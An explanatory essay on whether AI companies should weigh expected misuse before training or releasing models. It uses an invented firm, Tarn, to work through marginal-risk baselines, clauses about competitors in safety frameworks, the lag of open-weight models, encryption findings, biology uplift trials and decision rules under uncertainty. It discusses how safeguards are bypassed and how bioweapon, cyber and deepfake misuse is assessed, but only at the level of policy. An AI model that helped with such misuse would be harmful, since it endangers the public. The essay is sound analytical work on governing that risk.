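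Amodei now wants the law to impose such delays on all AI companies, blocking them from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. According to CyberScoop, he prefers this to limiting the computing power used for AI research, because a company could end the pause by building safer technology. He suggests that Congress could let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is necessary. Under his proposal, Tarn's managers would no longer make the final decision on whether their safeguards were good enough to continue training. Amodei still considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development altogether.

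## Added risk and the argument that others will build it anyway

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause mainly because it feared that less careful rivals would take the lead. Tarn could go further and argue that other companies' models already let people do the same harm, so one more model changes little. To judge that argument, Tarn has to estimate how much risk its model adds, and that estimate depends on the baseline it chooses.

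### What a model adds, and to what

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk at some baseline, while absolute risk is the total risk. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate. Nobody knows how likely a biological attack is, but Tarn can compare how far students get with and without its model.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known early case for this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that anyone assessing an open-weight model should first establish how much risk exists without such models and how well existing defences cope, then look for evidence of what the model adds. They found that research at the time was insufficient to determine the added risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

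*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several baselines with which a company can compare its model: no AI at all, whatever was available at some earlier date, its own previous model, or a competitor's model.

Tarn's verdict can change with the baseline even if its model stays the same. Suppose the expected number of deaths from biological attacks depends only on the best tool attackers can get. In this invented example, the number is 10 a year if attackers have no AI and 16 if they have the tools that already exist. It rises to 19 if a rival has published a model slightly weaker than Tarn's, and to 20 if Tarn releases its own. Suppose also that Tarn's rules forbid releasing a model that adds five or more deaths a year.

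| Baseline | Deaths at the baseline | Deaths with Tarn's model | Deaths added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 | 10 | Forbidden |
| Existing tools | 16 | 20 | 4 | Allowed |
| Rival's published model | 19 | 20 | 1 | Allowed easily |

The no-AI baseline attributes to Tarn six deaths that result from other people's tools. With the rival baseline, the answer depends on which firm releases its model first. If Tarn had published before its rival, Tarn's model would have added four deaths and the rival's weaker model none. Worse, if each firm treats the other's planned release as certain, Tarn counts one death and the rival counts none. The toll still rises by four, so three of those deaths are missing from both firms' assessments.

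To work out what difference its own release would make, Tarn should compare it with what would happen if it held back. That baseline should include a rival's model once the rival has published it, but not one rumoured for next spring. A government is responsible for the total risk, so it has more reason to compare that total with the risk in a world without AI, or at a fixed date in the past.

Comparisons with rivals help Tarn less with deepfakes than with weapons, because an attacker needs only one good model to build a weapon, while every new deepfake can hurt somebody new. Tarn might argue that 1,500 of its 2,000 expected victims would have suffered anyway, because the same abusers would have used another app. It would need evidence for that, and the Grok episode suggests that a free, convenient tool attracts many people who would not have looked for one.

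### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published frontier safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six had said or hinted that they considered risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives the provisions as they stood then. Several of the companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

| Company | What it compared | Conditions for lowering its safeguards |
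|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk |
| Google | Public models of similar ability have weaker security | None specified |
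| Meta | Whether a catastrophe would happen without this particular model | None specified |
| Microsoft | What the model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | None specified |
| Amazon | What the model adds to public research and existing tools | None specified |

In 2023 Anthropic's clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and the company said it would act on it only after consulting governments. A year later Anthropic had broadened the clause to cover any rival that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

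A company that relies on such a clause has to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival's safeguards work. These things are hard for a company to determine even for its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It would know much less about a competitor's model, since companies keep some of their safeguards secret.

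The total risk also stays the same only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both, as Williams and colleagues point out. These conditions may not hold. An attacker might know Tarn's popular service but not an obscure rival that would help him more. He might lack the computers to run downloaded weights. Or he might plan with one model and solve laboratory problems with the other. In any of these cases, weakening Tarn's safeguards would add more than the single death in the table.

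Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Comparing newcomers with good practice tends to raise standards, whereas an AI company that compares itself with its most careless rival has a reason to let standards fall.

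### How small steps add up

Even if every company measures marginal risk perfectly, the total can grow without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the expected toll starts at 10 deaths a year, and each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk left by the last. The first model adds one death a year and the tenth adds about 2.4, so none comes near Tarn's limit of five. After all ten, the toll is:

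10 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 26 deaths a year

That is about 2.6 times the starting figure. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. They distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid falling behind. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits such a race but still allows large cuts to safeguards. A company that blocks 99% of dangerous requests could drop to 60% and still be more protective than a rival that blocks 50%. To rule out such a cut, OpenAI would have to rely on its other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and it would judge that for itself.

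Defenders of these clauses reply that one company can't stop the growth by refusing to take part. If Tarn withholds one of the ten models and the other nine go ahead, the toll rises to about 24 deaths a year instead of 26. Tarn loses its customers, some to firms with weaker safeguards. It may also lose influence, because regulators listen to companies that have leading models and can explain what those models do. Google made a related point in its 2025 framework, writing that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

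The figures support the claim that Tarn can do little alone, but two deaths a year still matter. The claim about influence is harder to test, and it is suspiciously convenient, since every company can regard itself as the responsible one that must stay in front. Caution can also bring influence. Williams and colleagues note that a company known for safety may attract customers and staff and have more say over future rules. If Tarn mainly wants to understand dangerous models and warn others about them, it can train one and study it without releasing it, so the influence argument is a better reason to train than to release.

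A fixed baseline would stop the gradual growth. If regulators measured every model from the same starting toll of 10 deaths and allowed a total increase of less than five, the fourth model would bring the toll to 14.6 and pass, while the fifth would bring it to 16.1 and fail. But the fifth company would be turned down because of the deaths the first four models had added, and every company would have a reason to rush to be among the first four.

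A fixed baseline can also become outdated. Once somebody has published dangerous weights, the toll may stay high whatever Tarn does. A rule based only on the total would then block a model that added no danger and helped vaccine researchers. A better system would limit both the risk each model adds and the combined risk from all models, and would make every company strengthen its safeguards when the total gets too high. No single company can run such a system, because it would need information about its rivals' models and power over their releases.

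According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice appears to let companies compare their models with open-weight models when deciding how well to protect their weights. It is less clear whether they may make the same comparison when deciding how strongly to guard against misuse.

### If someone else would do it anyway

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar excuse in his 1973 contribution to *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can get a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he turns it down, it will go to a man who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. If only results matter, George should apparently take the job. Williams thought this reasoning left out something important, because George would be acting against convictions at the centre of his life.

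A company doesn't have convictions in that sense, though its engineers do. Tarn's excuse is also weaker than George's. There is only one job, so George keeps the enthusiast out by taking it. But the AI industry has no fixed number of places, so if Tarn and its rival both build models, the world has two models. Tarn can say it is replacing something worse only if its model takes the rival's place, for example by winning so many customers that the rival gives up.

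Jonathan Glover gave the classic reply to people who say their own contribution is too small to matter in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit steals one person's meal. The bandits later develop scruples, so on the next raid each of them takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all of them go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, however small its effect on any one person. The companies behind the ten models would be in much the same position as the bandits.

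Each of Glover's bandits adds something to the harm. Williams and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a contribution seems to make no difference. A man works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to give him a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the man would have fallen ill without that mine. Courts in some countries hold all the owners liable anyway. This seems right, since otherwise we would have to conclude that nobody wronged the man, even though asbestos from the mines killed him.

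The prediction that others will build a dangerous model can be self-fulfilling. If five companies each build one because they expect the other four to, all five predictions come true. A law or agreement that changed their expectations could change what they do. The prediction is therefore a good reason to adopt common rules, but a much weaker reason to ignore the harm in the meantime.

### How long a refusal lasts

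If Tarn refuses, others will probably still reach the same ability, but later. The time it takes the best open-weight models to catch up with the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how long that delay would be.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open-weight model a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models were also two to six months behind when they came out. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

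The gap seems wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this estimate still broadly held in December. Kimi matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks used to test attacks.

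These figures also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months when the questions were public but eight to ten when they were private. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

The effect of Tarn's refusal depends on its place in the industry. If Tarn is far behind the leaders, people can already download a model as good as Tarn's, and refusing delays nothing. If Tarn leads and had planned to publish its weights, holding back might keep the ability out of public hands for two to seven months. The delay could be longer, because followers learn from a leader's published methods and sometimes train on its models' answers. It could also be shorter because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

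### When a few months are worth having

A short delay may not be worth much by itself. If Tarn's model would add four deaths a year, holding it back for three months would prevent one. But in the earlier example, the same model saved 50 lives a year through faster medical research, so the delay would also lead to about 12 deaths that the research would have prevented.

A delay is more valuable if defenders can use the time. Suppose a new model can find 900 serious flaws in widely used software, and programmers can repair ten a day. If attackers and defenders get the model together, attackers have 900 flaws to choose from on the first day and will still have hundreds a month later. If defenders get it 90 days earlier, they can repair all 900 first. Some danger would remain because many users install repairs late. Even so, a delay of months is most valuable when the danger is greatest at the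 start and defenders can reduce it quickly.

Anthropic hoped for something like this when it gave Mythos to selected companies in April. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the delay mattered so much. He had argued that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model that month, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but not a new kind of disaster. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered similarly capable, had been available for over a month with little visible change. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to lure people to the site.

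By the end of October, after a rush of critical flaws that some called "Black October", Lambert was less sure that "fine" was the right word, though he largely stood by his argument. GLM-5.3 is also an imperfect test of that argument, because it came out months after selected companies had started using Mythos to find and repair flaws. The delay may partly explain why the model's first weeks were quiet.

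A delay of a few months would do less against a biological attack, because developing new vaccines or fitting buildings with better air filters takes years. It could still matter if it let a government finish a specific measure, such as a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. For deepfakes, a delay mainly spares the people abusers would have targeted during those months.

### The encryption findings of 2026

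Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

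*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked the two companies to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated with it. On December 8, the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

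The companies had given their own account three days earlier, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some current encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

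The case for a pause depends on how close other countries are to finding the same weaknesses. VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. A theft would add little to the danger if Chinese researchers were about to find the weaknesses anyway, but if they were years away, the American research would be the main source of risk and stopping it could delay the danger considerably. The companies stressed that "American labs are not the only research labs", which suggests that they expect others to catch up. Yet they withheld their methods, which makes sense only if they also think others have not caught up yet.

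A few months could matter a great deal here. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. If an outside group needed seven months from early December to find the weaknesses, it would succeed in July, just after the two companies had finished. If it needed only three, the companies' less critical systems could remain exposed for almost four months, and many other organisations will take longer to switch. The three- and seven-month estimates come from gaps between public models, but the companies made their discoveries with unreleased ones, so outsiders may need more time.

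A pause in research would not have given the same protection as secrecy, because nobody outside the companies could have known to hurry until the companies found the weaknesses. An attacker can also record encrypted messages today and read them once he learns how to break the encryption, so every month of using the old encryption exposes more secrets. Finding a weakness early and keeping the details private gives defenders a reason to act without giving attackers the method. VandeHei reports that the companies' progress led the NSA to issue its December 2 public warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

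The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports caution about publishing a discovery, particularly when people need time to repair systems already in use, but opposes slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people come to trust encryption when it survives attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, but her view of how the field tests its methods is common among cryptographers.

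Her argument is strongest where a replacement is available. When researchers find a weakness in an old code, people know what to stop using, and the new standards are ready. The argument doesn't carry over well to biology, because discovering how to make a virus more contagious doesn't give people a way to resist it. Goldwasser also gives Tarn only limited support, because slowing research may delay a rival's discovery even if it can't prevent it. The value of that delay depends on how much defenders can do before it ends.

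The reported request was about what the companies did with their models, not whether they trained them. The discoveries would have been hard to prevent at the training stage because mathematical ability, like coding skill, is too general to filter out of the training data. The companies would have had to give up training models that good at mathematics, and so lose everything else those models can do.

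## How each kind of rule handles uncertainty about misuse

Tarn's death tolls and probabilities are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Any rule that weighs expected misuse before training depends on forecasts of what a model will be able to do, who will try to abuse it and how far they will succeed. Developers and experts have made such forecasts since at least 2019, and we can check some of them against what happened.

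### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) mentions fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media among the possible misuses. The company published the smallest of four versions in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. Between releases, staff watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns.

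Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was doing it. These people seemed to know little about the technology, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the February announcement had prompted it, so OpenAI's warning may have drawn attention to the possible abuses. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but people rated the largest version's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72).

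The episode is weak evidence about whether the fears were exaggerated, because OpenAI could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had published everything in February. Students also built similar models during the delay, and one group published theirs. But the episode does show that a developer can learn from a smaller model before releasing a larger one.

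OpenAI learned more from GPT-3, which it hosted from June 2020. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company stopped hundreds of attempts at misuse, many of which it had not expected or had thought would be rare. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and users who acted out racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it feared long fake articles. A pilot study found that the limit had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts were the greater danger.

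OpenAI was right that people would misuse GPT-3 but partly wrong about how. If it had considered misuse when deciding whether to train the model, it would have given too much weight to some harms and missed others. This supports the controls view for common abuses, because a company hosting a model can correct such mistakes while people use it, but nobody can safely learn about biological attacks that way.

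### Trials with novices in biology

To study the biological risk without waiting for an attack, researchers can compare volunteers who have a model with volunteers who don't. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, describes two early studies. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without a language model. But both studies assessed work on paper, and carrying out a plan also takes laboratory skills, such as keeping cells alive.

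The nonprofit Active Site therefore ran a trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe recruiting 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, and nobody taught them the techniques. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus that doesn't cause disease.

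The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. However, the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model.

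These results are less reassuring than they look, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Combining all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The models may therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal. On the other hand, the researchers supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

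Models help novices much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. People with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The Active Site trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques, so it provides little evidence about people with such training.

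A more recent trial, reported in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026, was much smaller. The developer asked 20 people to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, without any laboratory work, to see whether its model Beam helped more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and included a significant outlier, but concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because a trial of 20 people can easily miss a large effect, and comparing two models can't show how much either helps compared with having no AI.

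Better trials are slow. The Active Site results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and companies had released stronger models in the meantime. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that rigorous studies don't fit commercial release schedules and suggests running one every six months. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

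### What forecasters got wrong

While the Active Site trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its outcome. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the AI group was 27%, about five times the actual figure of 5.2%. The virologists' median was 40% and the superforecasters' was 16%. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but knowing the subject did not guarantee a good forecast.

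An earlier survey by the same institute found the opposite error. Most of the 46 experts and 22 top forecasters surveyed expected AI to match a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

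Models passed difficult tests sooner than forecasters expected, but they helped beginners with lab work less than forecasters expected. The link between test scores and real harm is the hardest part to predict, so even a perfect forecast of Tarn's test scores would leave most of the uncertainty about biological attacks unresolved.

Estimates of the final harm vary widely. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2% and their estimates moved closer together. A single trial can therefore narrow a disagreement, but a firm that decides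 before training can't yet run one on its own model.

### Predicting abilities before training

Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a planned model will predict text. They train a series of small models, measure how the error falls as the models and their training data grow, and extend the resulting curve, known as a scaling law. But Tarn needs to know whether its model will be good at a specific task, such as working out why a virus experiment failed.

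In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether small models could predict how well larger ones would do. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On other tasks the results were noisy, showed no trend or got worse as models improved at predicting text. On some, models stayed near chance and then suddenly improved, which is the most dangerous pattern for Tarn because all its small models would look harmless. The patterns also depended on details of the experiment, and some tasks scaled predictably in one study and erratically in another.

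Newer methods predict performance more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned from the training histories of existing models and predicted accuracy on 66 tasks. Its predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. But it extends the scores a model has already achieved during training, so it is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one. Post-training adds uncertainty because it can bring out hidden abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar amounts of computing can perform very differently.

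How much Tarn can know in advance also depends on whether it is ahead of its rivals. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models that predict text equally well tend to have the same abilities, even when those abilities are hard to foresee. If Tarn's planned model will be about as good as an existing one, Tarn can learn a lot by testing the existing model before spending anything on training. A company whose model will be better than every existing one has nothing comparable to test. Companies that are behind therefore have the best evidence to use in a misuse review before training, but their models add the least to the danger.

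### How likely misuse has to be

When forecasts are this uncertain, a review's outcome often depends on how likely harm must be to count under the rule, and on who must provide the evidence.

| Rule | What has to be likely | How likely | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Harm to data subjects | No minimum, and severity also counts | The developer must show that data subjects' rights do not override its interest |
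| US biology policy | A dangerous result in the laboratory | "Non-trivial", in the view of experts | The applicant must show that the project is not dangerous research |
| Anthropic's policy in May 2025 | A model that significantly helps people make weapons | Too likely for the company to rule out | The company must show that the model is well below the threshold |

Data protection law requires more certainty about the developer's interest than about the harm. The European Data Protection Board says the interest must be "real and present, not speculative", so a vague hope that some later model will cure a disease might not qualify. Harms may lie in the future, and a grave one can count even if it is improbable. This difference is reasonable because a developer knows its own plans far better than a future victim can know what will happen to her.

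Tarn bears the burden of proof. In discussing whether outsiders can extract personal data from a model, the EDPB points out that withstanding the best-known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. The same is true of filters against deepfakes. If Tarn's testers tried 50 known tricks and the filter stopped them all, Tarn still doesn't know whether it will stop a new one.

Under the American biology policy, experts must instead see at least a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome. They don't have to be confident that it will happen, but the United States Government excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

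A minimum of this kind could exclude the risks that worry Tarn. A one in 100,000 chance of a million deaths is "highly unlikely", but its expected toll is ten deaths, the same as for a one in ten chance of 100 deaths. The policy largely avoids this problem because the outcomes on its list are laboratory results, such as a virus that spreads more easily. The wider consequences only have to be ones that "could" follow, so a scientist can't exempt a project from the policy just because an attack is improbable. The equivalent for AI would be to ask whether a model is reasonably likely to acquire a dangerous skill, not whether somebody is reasonably likely to use it to kill people. Tarn is also in a much better position to answer the first question.

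This standard depends on expert judgement, which is a weakness if the virologists' forecasts of the Active Site trial are typical. But experts are probably better at predicting what a change to a virus will do than how beginners will cope in a laboratory. The applicant carries most of the burden, since an agency can't fund potentially dangerous work until the review body confirms that it falls outside the ban.

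### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Anthropic used a more cautious standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model reached a dangerous threshold, or if the company had not determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had ruled out the need for these safeguards for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did better on the company's tests, and Anthropic later wrote on its Frontier Red Team page that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop weapons.

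In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but wanted "to bias towards caution" when it was unsure. Anthropic added classifiers that check requests and answers as people use the model, offered rewards for finding ways around them, and applied more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, which makes it harder to steal the very large file of model weights unnoticed.

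Anthropic could act quickly because, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, it had begun work on the safeguards before any model needed them. The safeguards' drawbacks were also fairly small. The classifiers required moderate extra computing and sometimes blocked harmless questions, but customers could still use the model. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

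Participants in the later laboratory trial could use several models, including Opus 4. The results did not prove that the models were dangerous, but they also could not exclude a 2.6-fold increase in success. People who accept these results can still disagree about safeguards, depending on whether they require proof of danger before adding them or proof of safety before leaving them out.

Anthropic's standard would be much harder to apply to the decision to train. Before training, a leading company can rule out almost nothing, so a rule against training any model that might be dangerous would stop nearly every ambitious project. Being unable to rule out danger is a good reason to add a filter that has small drawbacks and can be removed later. It is a weaker reason to give up a model that could save thousands of lives, unless the possible harm is extreme and no milder precaution would work.

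### A worked decision

Suppose Tarn expects a benefit of 100 units from training and releasing a model, but the model might also enable a disaster that costs 10,000. If *p* is the chance of the disaster, the expected value is:

100 − 10,000 × *p*

Tarn breaks even at a 1% chance of misuse. Two equally credible estimates put the chance at 0.2% and 3%, so release is worthwhile under the first but not the second. Tarn might try to decide by averaging them.

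| Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Expected value of release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (low estimate) | 20 | +80 |
| 0.77% (geometric mean) | 77 | +23 |
| 1% (break-even) | 100 | 0 |
| 1.6% (arithmetic mean) | 160 | −60 |
| 3% (high estimate) | 300 | −200 |

Tarn would stop if it combined the two estimates using the arithmetic mean (half their sum), but go ahead if it used the geometric mean (the square root of their product). The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the estimates is true and each is equally likely to be the true one, because Tarn would then have a 50% chance of facing a 3% risk of disaster. Forecasters sometimes prefer the geometric mean when they treat each estimate as a rough reading of the same quantity, because it stops one very high guess from dominating the result.

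The choice of averaging method matters even more with real forecasts. The arithmetic mean of the 0.005% and 1% in the outbreak survey is about 0.5%, but the geometric mean is only about 0.07%. A company that can choose the method after seeing the estimates can often get the result it wants, so a rule should fix the method beforehand.

Now suppose Tarn can run a perfect test after training that costs 5 and reveals which estimate is true. If the answer is 0.2%, Tarn releases the model and gains 80. If it is 3%, Tarn keeps the model locked away and gains nothing. Leaving aside the cost of training, the plan is worth:

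0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 35

Never training is worth 0, and training with a firm commitment to release is worth −60. The expected misuse therefore rules out committing to release, but it doesn't rule out training if Tarn can still decide against release. This is the release view's best argument. However, Tarn should not start if training itself costs more than 35.

The plan also depends on keeping the weights secure. If the test shows a 3% chance of disaster and Tarn withholds the model, a thief can still use it. A stolen model brings no benefit, so a theft in that case costs 300 in expectation. If the test shows 0.2%, Tarn releases the model anyway and theft adds nothing. With a chance of theft *t*, the plan is worth:

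35 − 0.5 × 300 × *t*

At the 2% chance of theft assumed earlier for Tarn, the value falls only to 32. It reaches zero when the chance of theft is about 23%, and above that Tarn is better off not training.

Any real test can miss a danger, and managers may ignore a bad result after spending so much on a model. Each time Tarn releases a model with a 3% chance of disaster, it loses 200 in expectation. If Tarn did this in 35% of the cases where the high estimate was true, because the test missed the danger or managers overruled the result, the plan would lose all its value even without any theft. Companies with weak tests or weak discipline therefore have more reason to weigh misuse before training.

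Good safeguards could make the test unnecessary. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell by about two thirds, to 0.4%, if companies kept their best models' weights private and defended those models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and if the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. A similar reduction in Tarn's example would bring even the high estimate down to 1%, the break-even point, and releasing without a test would be worth about 47. But Tarn can't pass a law on DNA orders, and it would lose part of the protection if it published the weights.

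### Four ways to decide

The calculation for Tarn maximises expected value. It requires Tarn to state its assumptions and count the people a model would help as well as those it would harm. Its main weakness is that a small change in a number nobody can check may reverse the answer. If the high estimate were 1.5% instead of 3%, the arithmetic mean would fall to 0.85% and Tarn would release without a test. A firm that wants to go ahead can usually find an expert whose estimate is low enough.

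Supporters of precaution prefer not to rely on such numbers. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This mild version of precaution would support Anthropic's safeguards in 2025. A stronger version requires avoiding whichever option has the worst possible outcome, which would mean never training Tarn's model.

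The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. If Tarn doesn't train the model, a pandemic might kill a million people whom a faster vaccine could have saved. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would focus on the worst case only when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. A model built only to design contagious viruses comes close to meeting these conditions, but Tarn's general model doesn't, because people care a great deal about medical research.

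Engineers often deal with uncertainty by adding a safety margin, as when they build a bridge to carry several times the expected load. Google's alert thresholds, which warn staff before a model becomes dangerous, apply the same idea. Tarn could require the estimated chance of disaster to be no more than a tenth of the break-even level, or 0.1%. But the right factor is hard to choose. A factor of ten would block the release even at the low estimate of 0.2%, and if that estimate were true, Tarn would lose a benefit of 80. Margins can also build up without anyone choosing the total. If the testers, the managers and a regulator each double the estimate to be safe, the final figure is eight times the original.

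Tarn can also proceed in reversible steps, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-2. This works well for common misuse. If Tarn first gives access to 1% of its expected 20 million users, it should find about 20 people making deepfakes, which is enough to start improving its filters. Tarn would learn very little about biological attacks from a small trial, because they are so rare.

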